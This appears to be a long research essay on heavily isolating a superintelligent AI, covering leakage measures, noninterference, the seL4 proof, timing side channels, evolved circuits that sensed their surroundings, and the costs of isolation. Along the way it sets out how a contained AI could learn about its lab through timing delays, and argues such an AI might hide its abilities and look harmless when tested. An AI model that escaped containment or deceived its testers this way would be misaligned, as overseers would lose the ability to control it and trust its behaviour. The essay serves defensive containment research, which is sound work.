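Even with an exact count of bits, developers could not tell from the number alone whether a leak is significant. Just over 8 billion people are alive, and 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, so 33 bits, about the space four letters take up in a text file, are enough to single out any one of them. Bits that identify the researcher who watches the AI at night matter far more than a million bits about the weather outside the building. The 1,000 bits that a very short generator might reveal could in principle identify 30 people.

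Mutual information is also an average, so it can hide a serious leak. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) discusses an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, in which two programs handle a secret 64-bit number. One program prints the whole number if it is a multiple of eight, and otherwise prints 1. The other always prints the last nine bits. The table compares the two programs, and its last column gives maximal leakage, which Issa and colleagues introduce as an alternative measure.

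| Program | Mutual information | Chance of then guessing the number in one try | Maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the whole number if it is a multiple of eight | 8.17 bits | Just over 1 in 8 | 61 bits |
| Always prints the last nine bits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ | 9 bits |

Mutual information ranks the program that always prints nine bits as slightly worse, but anyone trying to steal the number would much prefer the other program. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that an average suits engineers who will use the same channel many times, but not a situation where an adversary sees only one output or a few. A contained AI may be in that situation, seeing only one world.

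Smith proposed measuring the chance of guessing the secret in one try. Min-entropy leakage is the number of times this chance doubles, on average, when the guesser sees the output. A leak of 10 bits multiplies the chance by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so it raises a one-in-a-million chance to about one in a thousand. If the AI already had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the same leak could make a correct guess certain. The harm from a given number of bits therefore depends on how hard the secret was to guess before the leak.

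Min-entropy leakage measures how much the AI's chance of guessing the whole of S improves. A real adversary might care only about one guard's first name, and the developers may not know which detail it wants. Maximal leakage covers this case. If the maximal leakage is 10 bits, the AI's chance of guessing anything that depends on S rises by a factor of at most 1,024. Issa and colleagues prove that the same limit holds if the AI decides what to guess after seeing the world, needs only an approximate answer or has several tries. They mention an experiment in which the timing of a person's keystrokes cut the search for their password by a factor of at least 250, which corresponds to a leak of about 8 bits.

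The limit also covers facts that nobody thought to include in S, provided that they affect the virtual world only through facts in S. If S includes the lead designer's name, the developers need not list the designer's home town, even though someone could look it up from the name. But if the designer loves sailing and has filled the world with boats, that love of sailing has affected the world directly and has to be in S too.

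Maximal leakage still averages over possible worlds. Suppose a generator has a fault that writes a 20-bit secret openly into one world in a thousand and reveals nothing in the others. The mutual information is only 0.02 bits. The maximal leakage is about 10 bits, which is a better warning, but an AI in one of the faulty worlds learns all 20. Issa and colleagues intend their measure for designers who can tolerate a disclosure if it is rare enough. Developers who expect a superintelligence may want a limit that holds in every world.

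The developers could not establish any of these limits just by generating worlds and checking them. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage grows with the number of possible outputs, and grows without limit as the rarest possible secret becomes rarer. The number of possible virtual worlds is astronomical, so the guarantee would have to come from analysing the design. The choice of measure matters only if the developers allow some leakage, because mutual information and maximal leakage are both zero when V and S are independent.

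### Suspecting makers without any evidence

If the leakage is zero, the AI's observations do not change the probability of any hidden fact. But the AI still has its prior, the probabilities it gave to those facts before it observed anything, and the guarantee does not make those probabilities low or inaccurate. This is the deepest objection to heavy containment, and Chalmers had it in mind when he wrote that a superintelligence might find ways to escape based on the "bare possibility" that it had designers.

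The definition cannot rule this out, because it doesn't measure whether makers exist. Every laboratory the developers consider in their calculation has built a virtual world and put an AI in it. A fact true of all of them leaves no uncertainty for V to reduce, so it counts as zero bits even if the AI is sure of it. The makers' ability to build computers and their interest in creating a mind also count as zero bits.

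Nick Bostrom's simulation argument shows how someone could come to suspect that their world has makers without finding any trace of them. If there are on average n simulated civilisations for every unsimulated one, then n/(n + 1) of all civilisations are simulated. For example, if one in 100 unsimulated civilisations runs simulations, and each of those simulates 10,000 civilisations, then n is 100 and about 99% of all civilisations are simulated. A person who cannot tell which kind they live in should then think theirs is very likely simulated.

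Bostrom does not claim that these numbers are right. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) summarises the argument as showing that one of three things is true: we are probably simulated, most unsimulated civilisations choose not to create simulated people, or most of them die out first. Chalmers allows for other obstacles too, such as the possibility that simulated beings cannot be conscious. But even small probabilities give a reason for suspicion. Someone who gives a 10% chance that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible, and an independent 10% chance that anyone would make many of them, should give a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated.

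A contained AI could use this argument only if it had some reason to think that minds can run on computers and that somebody would want to run many of them. In a world without computers, like Cannell's, it would have to think of both ideas for itself. If its world allows computers, the AI can infer that its makers do what its own society does, but this inference is only as reliable as the society's resemblance to the makers. Chalmers suggests science, engineering and prediction as likely motives for simulators, because people run simulations for those reasons now. An AI that had grown up among simulated people could make the same guess and be right. An AI in a theorem prover would have no society to reason from.

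The philosopher Jesse Prinz took the simulation argument a step further in a reply to Chalmers's 2010 article. As Chalmers recounts it, Prinz argued that if a rapid rise to superintelligence is likely, it has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings have probably created us as simulations. Those beings would then probably destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them.

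This is very speculative as a prediction about humanity, but a contained AI that reasoned this way about its own situation would be accurate. Without knowing any particular facts about its makers, it would have concluded that they are watching for signs of danger and will shut it down if they see any. It would then have a reason to hide its abilities.

Chalmers replied to Prinz that most simulations probably run unobserved and pose little danger to their creators. He had no more facts about the creators than Prinz did, yet he reached the opposite conclusion. A contained AI would have the same difficulty, because nothing in its world would help it decide whether its makers reward kindness, ambition or obedience, or never look at it at all.

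These possibilities do not cancel out completely, however. Presumably, more makers would be alarmed by an AI that looks dangerous than would be pleased by one. An AI could therefore decide from its prior alone to look harmless, since this is sensible with almost any makers. Even a perfect guarantee of isolation would not ensure that the AI behaves honestly when tested.

Escape is harder to plan under this kind of isolation, because it usually requires knowing particular facts about the laboratory. Suppose two laboratories differ in every fact hidden from the AI but would produce the same worlds with the same probabilities. The AI would then try the same things equally often in both. An appeal designed for a lonely night guard would fail in a laboratory with no guards, and the AI could not tell which laboratory it was in. A superintelligence would also be no better than anyone else at guessing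 a release code of 64 random bits. Even with a billion tries, its chance would be about one in 18 billion.

A code with only a million possibilities would offer no protection against an AI that could make a million tries, so the developers would have to limit the number of attempts as well as the information. Any response to a failed attempt would also become part of V and could reveal something.

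No limit on V can hide facts that an intelligent being could have guessed from the start. For example, if nine out of ten species that invent computers use binary arithmetic, an AI that assumes its makers use binary will be right nine times out of ten.

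## The computer beneath the virtual world

Besides its prior and its virtual world, an AI may learn about the outside from the physical computer that runs that world. The computer slows down when another program is busy and warms up on a summer afternoon. Anything about the machine that changes the AI's thinking is an input the designers did not choose. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted the AI's computations inside the virtual world too, "not merely its action, reward, and sense streams".

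### A mind made of simulated matter and a mind run beside it

Chalmers described two ways to give a virtual world intelligent inhabitants, and only the first clearly meets this requirement. In that design, the AI's brain is made of the same simulated matter as the rocks and trees, and it thinks because the laws of the virtual world move that matter around. The AI could study every part of this brain and see that it obeys those laws, without learning anything about the processor underneath. If the computer stopped for a week, the AI's thoughts would stop along with everything else in its world, so no clock there would show that any time had passed.

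The drawback is the amount of processing required. Chalmers expects that simulating something like an entire physical world would take an enormous amount, and that simulating the detailed physics of a whole brain would strain a laboratory's resources much more than other kinds of AI would. Conway's Game of Life illustrates the overhead. People have built working computers out of its cells, but one step of such a computer takes thousands of steps of the grid, and each grid step updates a large number of cells.

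The second design, which needs less computing power, runs the AI's mind as a separate program connected to a simulated body. Besides finding no brain in that body, the AI might notice differences in timing. Suppose the mind runs at a constant speed while the landscape slows down whenever the computer has a lot of rain to calculate. The AI would then have more time to think between one moment of the simulated world and the next during a storm than on a clear day. It could conclude that some process produces its world and has more work to do during storms.

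Chalmers also points out that an AI that cannot find its own brain cannot improve it, so makers who wanted to study self-improvement would have to give the AI a special way to inspect and reprogram its own mind. That would show it real code, with a structure and number formats that people had chosen. The AI might instead build computers inside its world and design new minds on them, but those minds would take as much computing power to run as the ones in the first design.

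In principle, a separate program could be isolated as well as a simulated brain. The designers would have to define the program exactly, as one of the laws of the virtual world, and let that world advance only after the program completed a fixed number of steps. The AI's thoughts would then depend only on the state of the virtual world, as long as the computer made no mistakes.

Ordinary AI software often falls short of this. Large models add up long lists of numbers on many processors at once, and rounding can make the total depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. When the order depends on which processor finishes first, the condition of the hardware slightly changes the AI's calculations.

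### Evolved circuits that used their surroundings

Two experiments with electronic circuits show that a search for good performance can turn such physical effects into useful inputs without anyone intending it. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Thompson used a chip with cells that software can reconnect. The goal was a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any parts outside the chip. A program started with 50 random layouts for a block of 100 cells, tested each one on the real chip, and bred new layouts from the better ones with random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit showed no visible errors.

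Only 32 of the cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. Thompson suggests they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. When he loaded the same layout onto a different part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%, so the circuit had also adapted to small peculiarities of the original cells.

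Thompson's chip had no way to keep time except the natural speed of its components, which changes with temperature. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the high tone occasionally dropped, although it should have stayed up. When he opened the laboratory windows and the chip cooled to 23.5°C, the output for the low tone occasionally rose, although it should have stayed down. Someone who saw only these errors could have worked out whether the room was warm or cold.

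*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment meant to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, from ten transistors. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. But some circuits earned high scores without oscillating, apparently by amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough to pass for an oscillation during the measurement, which lasted two thousandths of a second.

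Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate also responded to a person's hand nearby. Some of the successful oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on another bench. The experimenters had not given the circuits a sensor for any of these things.

An AI that runs as ordinary software has far less freedom than these circuits, because it cannot rewire its processor, and engineers design digital chips to hide small voltage changes from the programs running on them. Babcock and colleagues mention speculation that software might make ordinary components work as radios by creating and detecting interference, though they admit this may seem unlikely. Bird and Layzell's circuits achieved the detection, but on hardware built to be rearranged. The more realistic concern is that training an AI on real hardware could favour any physical effect that happened to raise its score,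 as the search for circuits did.

Bird and Layzell also argue that a simulation cannot produce a truly new kind of sensor. Whoever writes the simulation must specify how each part of the environment affects each part of the creature, so the creature can use only the effects that its author included. This is a disadvantage for biologists who want to study how ears evolved, but it is what a designer of virtual worlds needs. A creature made entirely of simulated matter would not grow an aerial for real radio waves even after a billion years of evolution, as long as the computer followed the simulation's rules exactly.

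### An exact definition of having no way in

In computer security, noninterference means that one part of a system has no effect on what another part observes. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave the property this name in *Security Policies and Security Models*. According to SRI, the research institute where they worked, it became a formal basis for military rules that keep different levels of classified information apart.

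Goguen and Meseguer divide a system's users into groups. One group does not interfere with another if nothing it does changes what the other sees. For containment, the second group is the AI and the first is the whole outside world, including the researchers, the other programs on the computer and the weather.

Let w be any sequence of events in which each event carries a label for whoever caused it. Let p(w) be the same sequence without the events that the outside world caused. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every possible w,

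what the AI observes after w = what the AI observes after p(w).

This definition needs no probabilities, so the developers do not have to imagine all the laboratories that might have built the virtual world, as they do when calculating mutual information. But its condition must hold for every possible sequence, and testing cannot check them all.

A system can easily fail to isolate the AI from outside information. Suppose the AI shares a processor with one of the laboratory's own programs, and they take turns of 10 milliseconds each, with the laboratory's program going first. If a researcher is logged in, the laboratory's program starts a long operation just before its turn ends. The processor cannot switch to the AI until that operation finishes, so the AI's turn starts 1 millisecond late. The table compares what the AI observes with and without a researcher logged in.

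| Sequence of events | AI's turn begins | AI reads a shared clock | AI has no clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| w: a researcher is logged in, so the laboratory's program overruns | After 11 ms | 11 ms | Nothing |
| p(w): the same sequence without the laboratory's action | After 10 ms | 10 ms | Nothing |

The two clock readings differ, so the system does not satisfy noninterference. If the AI knows the normal schedule and initially thought it equally likely that a researcher was or was not logged in, it has learned exactly one bit of information. It learned this even though the laboratory's program never sent it a message and the two programs shared no memory.

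Taking away the clock may not be enough, because the AI could use the virtual world as one. Suppose the AI's turn always ends 20 milliseconds after the start, the AI performs a million steps of thought per millisecond, and the virtual world shows it a new picture at the start of every turn. If the AI counted its steps from one picture to the next, it would get 9 million when a researcher was logged in and 10 million otherwise. The designers could prevent this by showing the next picture after a fixed number of the AI's own steps, however long those steps took.

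The AI gets 50 turns a second. If the delay on each turn depended on a different secret bit, the AI could collect 33 bits in two-thirds of a second, enough to single out one person among everyone alive.

### The seL4 proof

The best-known proof of noninterference for real software is about seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what memory each program can use and when it can run. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved in *seL4* that programs in one partition, or walled-off part of the computer, can receive information from another partition only through channels that the system's owner has allowed. A computer checked every step of the proof, which covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code.

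The proof assumes that all the programs are malicious, work together and know the code of the whole system. It covers storage channels, which carry information through stored data such as the contents of memory. It also covers information a program could deduce from the results of its requests to the kernel.

Developing the proof exposed leaks that surprised people who had worked with seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object only when the last reference to it disappears, so a program that gave up its own reference might discover whether another partition still had one. Murray and colleagues dealt with this by requiring a spare copy of every reference that crosses between partitions, stored where no program can delete it, so that no program ever holds the last reference.

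The guarantee holds only if the hardware, the compiler (which translates C into machine instructions), about 450 lines of lower-level code and the start-up code all work correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later described a proof that the machine code matches the C code, which removes much of the need to trust the compiler. The hardware assumption is harder to remove. Murray and colleagues imagine moving seL4 to a new processor with extra storage registers that the kernel neither reads nor clears. One program could leave a message there for the next, and the proof might still hold because its model of the hardware would not include those registers.

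The proof does not cover exact timing. Programs in every partition can observe the passage of time, and a program in seL4 could overrun its turn by making a request to the kernel just before the end, the same weakness as in the example with the two programs. The kernel could refuse requests near the end of a turn, but this would waste processing time. Programs can also affect one another's speed through the cache, a small, fast memory that they share. The kernel can empty the cache whenever it switches partitions, or give each partition its own section.

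Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can completely rule out timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the best one can expect is to reduce how much information they carry. A reduced leak is acceptable for many ordinary secrets. Heavy containment is harder because an AI may have a long time to listen, and even one bit an hour adds up to 8,760 bits in a year.

The proof also allows a contained AI to learn some facts it is not supposed to know. The AI could learn the fixed schedule by which the partitions take turns, and from that discover that other partitions share its computer.

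A more practical obstacle is that the 2013 proof by Murray and colleagues applies to a computer with a single processor and with direct memory access switched off. Direct memory access lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor, and the graphics processors that run large AI models rely on it to move data quickly. Babcock and colleagues expected graphics processors to be a problem because their control software is very complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware. A laboratory that ran a current AI system on seL4 therefore could not assume that the proof covered it.

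### Proofs that AI can now write

Murray and colleagues spent about 51 person-months on the information-flow proof. It built on an earlier proof of the kernel's correctness, which had taken about 25 person-years. AI has since made some kinds of software proof much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they do not rely on a compiler to preserve the properties.

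According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where automated tests enter the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that each program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, in a mathematical model of a particular type of processor running Linux.

These proofs are useful for containment because a memory error can let a program read data it should never see. But they do not establish noninterference. A program could be proven never to crash and still show the AI the name of the researcher on duty. Proving that a program never crashes requires considering each possible run by itself, while proving noninterference requires comparing pairs of runs that differ only in the secret and showing that the AI observes the same thing in both.

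If the cost of noninterference proofs falls in the same way, developers may be able to verify much more of a container than just a small kernel. A separate program can check the proof, so developers would not have to trust the AI that wrote it, but they would still have to check that the theorem described the protection they wanted. They should also use a different AI from the one they intend to contain, because writing the proof would require detailed knowledge of the container.

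### A sealed computer can still hold an informative world

Noninterference guarantees that no channel leads in from outside. Heavy containment also needs a guarantee that the contents of the virtual world reveal nothing significant, and proofs about software do not provide it.

Suppose the developers put an English dictionary in the virtual world, start the AI and seal the computer perfectly. Nothing that happens outside can change what the AI observes from then on, so the system satisfies noninterference. But the AI can read the dictionary and learn that the makers of its world have trains, lawyers and toothache. Goguen and Meseguer stated explicitly that they did not address cases in which someone infers forbidden information from permitted information.

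The opposite failure is also possible. The developers might build a world from a few short mathematical rules, which would reveal almost nothing about the developers, but run it on a computer with a shared clock. The AI could then learn about the laboratory from delays that are not part of the rules.

The mutual-information limit holds only if the description of the virtual world leaves nothing out. A proof of noninterference supports this by showing that events in the laboratory after the world starts do not affect the AI through the channels the proof covers. The developers can then concentrate on what they put into the world before starting it.

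### Encryption and proofs about actions

Babcock and colleagues list homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, among the methods of heavy containment. Suppose you want a computer to add 12 and 25 without revealing either number to it. You add a secret 30 to the first and a secret 61 to the second, and send it 42 and 86. It adds them to get 128 and keeps the last two digits, 28. You subtract the two secrets, 91 in total, and get −63. Adding 100 gives 37, the sum of 12 and 25.

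This simple scheme can only add. A fully homomorphic scheme can also multiply, and with both operations a computer can do any calculation that fits within a fixed number of steps, including an AI's. The computer would then run the AI without being able to decrypt its thoughts, and the AI's output would be unreadable without the key. The encryption is a strong barrier to outgoing messages until someone decrypts the output to use it.

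Encryption does much less to stop information from reaching the AI. The AI works with the real values of its data, so it can use a staff list that someone encrypts and includes in the input. Encryption does help by turning the whole calculation into a fixed series of additions and multiplications. None of these steps reads a clock or measures a delay, so a slow processor makes the answer arrive later but doesn't change it. Developers could get the same benefit without encryption by running the same fixed steps on ordinary data. Either way, they would have to trust the hardware to do the arithmetic correctly.

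*Containment Verification* also concerns what passes from the AI to the outside. Its proof represents the AI as an empty procedure that may return any action of the permitted types. In the published code, this procedure takes the container's constants and variables as inputs, so the guarantee would hold even if the AI knew the container's entire state. The proof therefore does not help keep information from the AI.

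The guarantee also depends on every external effect passing through the verified software. It does not cover flaws in the operating system or the hardware. The paper mentions Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that had existed for nearly a decade before its recent disclosure.

The same approach could work in the other direction. Developers could represent the outside world as a procedure that may return anything, and prove that the AI's observations never depend on what the procedure returns. This would prove noninterference. The table compares these methods with the limit on mutual information.

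| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 information-flow proof | Stored data crosses between partitions only through permitted channels | Exact timing, hardware faults and the contents of the AI's world |
| No-crash proofs for libraries | The tested code exits normally within the stated limits | Whether outside information reaches the AI |
| Homomorphic encryption | Nobody without the key can read the AI's data or output | What information people give the AI |
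| *Containment Verification* | No forbidden action passes through the verified software | What the AI knows, and effects that bypass the software |
| Limit on mutual information | The described world reveals few bits about the hidden facts | Whether the description includes everything that reaches the AI |

### Whether anyone can prove containment at all

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that the theory of computation rules out a general solution. Their argument rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

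Suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker, which could examine any program and determine whether running it would harm people. Take any harmless program T, and write a second program that runs T and then does something harmful. The second program will cause harm only if T stops, since otherwise it will never reach the harmful step. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether T stops. Because T could be any harmless calculation, this would solve a problem that Turing proved unsolvable, so no such checker can exist. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that we cannot in general contain a superintelligence, since it could run any program, including ones whose effects no checker can predict.

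The same reasoning applies to information coming in. A program could run T and then show the AI a secret. This program would violate noninterference only if T stops, so no general test can decide which systems satisfy noninterference.

But developers only need a proof for the system they intend to use, which Turing's theorem does not rule out, and they can design the system to make the proof easier. No program can decide whether an arbitrary operating system keeps its partitions separate, but Murray and colleagues proved that seL4 does, under their assumptions. Developers can also reject any design they cannot prove safe. They will reject some safe designs, but they will accept an unsafe one only if an assumption is false or they have proved the wrong property.

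*Containment Verification* avoids the problem in another way, with a proof that does not require predicting what the AI will do. A proof of noninterference could likewise treat the AI as an arbitrary program and cover only the system that supplies its inputs.

Alfonseca and colleagues' argument is a bigger problem for a laboratory that wants to use what a superintelligence produces. If the AI writes a program to run a power station, someone has to decide whether the program is safe, and no checker can give the right answer for every program the AI might write. The laboratory could accept only programs that come with a proof of safety, but it would first have to define safety in a form a computer can check. This is much harder for a power station, which affects people in many ways, than for a kernel that only has to keep its partitions apart.

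## What isolation costs and what an isolated AI can be used for

An AI that knew nothing about our world could not design a useful power station, because it would not know what materials we have or how much electricity we need. The data processing inequality implies that a perfectly isolated AI cannot work out either its makers' secrets or the facts they would like it to use. Suppose exactly one of a million equally plausible molecules cures a disease, and which one depends entirely on human biology. An AI with no information about human biology would have a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right molecule, however intelligent it was.

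An isolated AI could still work on questions that have the same answer in any world, such as those in mathematics, algorithms and games with stated rules. People could also study the AI itself, for example to see whether one design cheats more often than another. Chalmers thought the limits of the computer running a virtual world would also limit how far an AI could improve itself inside that world, so researchers could examine early systems without worrying about a runaway rise in intelligence.

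### A theorem and a drug

Suppose the developers ask for a proof that every whole number is the sum of four squares. Mathematicians have known this since 1770, so it would make a good test. In symbols, the request is

∀n ∃a ∃b ∃c ∃d n = a·a + b·b + c·c + d·d.

This statement has 27 symbols. If the formal language has 32 symbols, each symbol takes 5 bits, so the statement can reveal at most 135 bits about the people who chose it. The AI might guess that they are interested in whole numbers, and perhaps that they either cannot prove the theorem or are testing whether the AI can. A proof checker can verify the AI's proof, so nobody has to read it.

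Suppose the developers ask for a drug to treat a human disease. The protein the drug has to act on might be a chain of 300 amino acids. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so specifying the chain takes only about 1,300 bits. But an AI that knew nothing about atoms couldn't interpret it. The developers would also have to explain chemistry, body temperature, how the liver breaks down foreign molecules and which side effects patients will tolerate. The human genome, which directly describes the developers' bodies, takes about 775 megabytes at 2 bits per letter.

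The request also reveals that the makers fall ill and badly want help. Chalmers imagined an AI that wins its freedom by promising to cure diseases, and an AI given this request would know which disease to mention. A proof checker couldn't verify the answer, because someone would eventually have to test the drug on people.

Chemists could disguise part of the work as a geometry puzzle. They would give the AI a list of points that attract or repel one another and ask for a second set of points that fits closely among them. A puzzle with 1,000 points, each with three 16-bit coordinates, takes 48,000 bits. The AI might still notice that the points lie along a folded chain. People would also have to do all the work before and after the puzzle themselves.

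| Request | What the AI has to know | What this reveals about us | How people can check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win a board game | The rules | A few habits of the game's designers | Play against it |
| Prove a stated theorem | The statement and the rules of logic | A mathematical interest | Run a proof checker |
| Find a faster algorithm | Which operations a computer can do, and what each costs | That we use computers, and roughly what kind | Prove it correct and time it |
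| Fit a shape into a molecule | The positions of atoms and the forces between them | Some of our chemistry | Calculate, then experiment |
| Design a drug | Chemistry, human biology and the disease | Our bodies, our weaknesses and what we want | Test it on people |

### Skill learned from rules alone

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) showed how far a program can get without human examples when the rules supply everything it needs. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. A neural network estimated how promising each move was and predicted who would win, and the program used these estimates to search ahead and choose its moves. After each game, it adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had preferred and the winner. The first games were nearly random, but the search usually found better moves than the network had suggested, so the network could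 keep improving by learning from them. After less than a day of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was beating the strongest existing programs.

Games suit this method because the rules provide both an opponent and a score. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out that proving a specified theorem is similar, since the reward is fixed in advance. But much progress in mathematics involves finding the statement as well as the proof. Rewarding an AI whenever it reaches something new works well for learning to solve a maze, but badly in mathematics, where most new statements are uninteresting.

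### Mathematics without human text

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, tested how much logic an AI could learn from three axioms and one rule. The domain was propositional logic, which deals with words such as "not" and "implies". Their first axiom is A → (B → A), where the arrow means "implies". The second is (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)). The third relates a statement to its negation. The rule allows anyone who has both X and X → Y to conclude Y. Even the obvious theorem A → A takes five steps:

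1. Put A → A in place of B in the first axiom: A → ((A → A) → A).
2. Put A → A in place of B, and A in place of C, in the second axiom: (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)).
3. Apply the rule to lines 1 and 2: (A → (A → A)) → (A → A).
4. Put A in place of B in the first axiom: A → (A → A).
5. Apply the rule to lines 4 and 3: A → A.

The AI began by choosing steps at random. Whenever it arrived at a single formula, that formula was a theorem, even if the AI had been aiming for another one. The AI learned from the steps that led to the theorem and added the theorem to its list of goals. After each round of training, the software selected general theorems that the AI could not reliably prove again, and let the AI use each one as a single step. These shortcuts mattered because an attempt could have at most seven steps.

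After six rounds, the AI had 38 shortcuts and had discovered tens of thousands of theorems, including nine of 30 problems from a logic textbook. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, solved about seven at its high effort setting, but it had one try at each problem, while the smaller AI made more than 200,000 attempts in every round. Ota and colleagues do not claim to have beaten language models in general. GPT-5 solved more of the textbook problems when its prompt included the 38 shortcuts, so some of the theorems were useful outside the experiment.

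This comes close to the isolation that Babcock and colleagues had in mind. Ota and colleagues used the textbook problems only to score the AI, so it did not learn which theorems people care about. But propositional logic is a tiny part of mathematics. A computer can check a formula with three letters by trying all eight combinations of true and false. Ota and colleagues leave richer systems, such as set theory, to future work.

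Gauthier and Urban (2025), in *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, got further into ordinary arithmetic by giving their system more help. In each of 16,197 problems, the system had to prove that two programs always produce the same sequence of numbers. For example, one program adds up the numbers from 1 to x, and the other calculates (x² + x)/2. A proof by induction shows that the two agree at 0, and that if they agree at any number, they also agree at the next. The hard part is often finding the right statement to prove by induction. The system started with statements generated by brute force, trained a network on those that had led to proofs, and used the network to suggest more.

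It eventually solved 5,565 problems, compared with 2,265 for three existing provers given 60 seconds. Several methods that used hand-written rules of thumb solved 5,079 between them, and the learning system solved 1,272 that they had missed. The system started learning from nothing, but a human-written prover checked its suggestions, and the sequences came from a human-compiled catalogue. Such a catalogue can contain embedded clues. This one includes the local stops on a New York subway line, although a list like that is unlikely to appear among problems about short programs.

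Systems that invent their own problems without human guidance can also drift away from useful ones. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) studies pairs of AIs in which one proposes theorems and the other proves them. It shows that the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the possible theorems are well enough connected. In practice, however, the proposing AI tends to produce artificially complicated theorems rather than fundamental ones. The paper suggests rewarding variety, which might help, but varied theorems could still be useless. Developers could supply better problems themselves, but each one would give the AI a little more information about what interests people.

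More powerful systems have relied on human mathematics. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind's prover AlphaProof practised on 80 million problems, which software produced by translating mathematics into a formal language. When a problem was particularly hard, AlphaProof also trained on variants of it. Like AlphaZero, it learned from its own attempts, but people had largely determined which problems it tried. The major mathematical results of 2026 came from models trained on human writing, so they do not show that an isolated system could achieve the same.

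Some investors are betting that learning from experience will overtake learning from human text. David Silver, one of AlphaZero's creators, founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). EQT Ventures' *on a mission to make first contact with superintelligence* describes the goal as a system that starts with elementary motor skills and eventually rediscovers language, science and technology.

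A system that learns from experience would not necessarily be isolated. If it had a robot body in an ordinary building, it could learn a great deal about people without reading any text. But if learning from experience turned out to be the best route to high ability, developers would give up much less by isolating a system, because they would already have a reason to do without human text.

### Values and manipulation

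Isolation also conflicts with value learning, which means programming an AI to learn what people value and to act on it. Babcock and colleagues point out that this requires information about people's preferences, which would also help the AI manipulate people. They suggest that some of this information might be enough to develop value learning but not for manipulation, though they give no example. They expect value learning to weaken the protection that comes from hiding information, so developers would need stronger barriers of other kinds.

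One possible subset would show what people choose but not how to change their choices. Suppose a hospital asks patients whether they would accept an operation. If it says that 90 out of 100 patients survive, 75% accept. If it presents the same facts by saying that 10 out of 100 die, only 60% accept. A manipulator could use this difference, so the developers give the AI only the answers to the first wording. The AI then concludes that 75% of people want the operation, although a fifth of those people may have been responding to the wording. To learn what people really want, an AI needs to know how their choices go wrong, which is also what a manipulator needs to know.

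Another possibility is to give the AI people's average preferences instead of records about individuals. It could learn that most people would rather lose money than a hand, but nothing about the guard on duty. This could make it harder to trick people with personal appeals, but would give very little protection against bribes and threats, because the averages would still show what people value and therefore what to offer them or take away. Babcock and colleagues expect that an AI with other advanced abilities, such as inventing technology, might be able to make compelling offers.

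The developers could also keep the preferences in a separate model outside the container and show the AI only a score for each of its actions. This would hide the reasons behind the scores. But if each score is a whole number from 0 to 255, it can carry 8 bits, so a million scores could reveal up to a megabyte of information about human preferences.

An isolated AI might instead learn a general concern for others without learning anything specific about us, which Cannell hoped to test in his simboxes. But this may not be enough. Chalmers thought that if an AI valued human existence only because it valued all conscious or intelligent life, our chances of survival would be "at best unclear". It might decide that the Earth could support more conscious beings if they were not human. Developers would probably have to teach the AI about people before relying on it, and its ignorance would then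 no longer be a safeguard.

### Why competitors would reject heavy isolation

Babcock and colleagues expect competing developers to accept light containment, which hardly interferes with their work, and to reject heavy containment, which would put them behind. Developers may also reject a container that is too annoying to set up. Babcock and colleagues think a container that works only up to a point is even worse, because a researcher who reaches its limits may disable something essential to security to continue. A strong container can therefore protect less than a weaker one if people bypass it.

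Isolation may cost a company more in lost sales than in engineering. Filtering adds little to the cost of training, and a filtered model can still do most of what customers want. A company that isolated its AI completely could sell proofs, algorithms and game players, but not a general assistant or an AI programmer that works on customers' software. Its competitors could sell all of these. Heavy isolation is therefore more realistic for a separate research project than for a company's main product.

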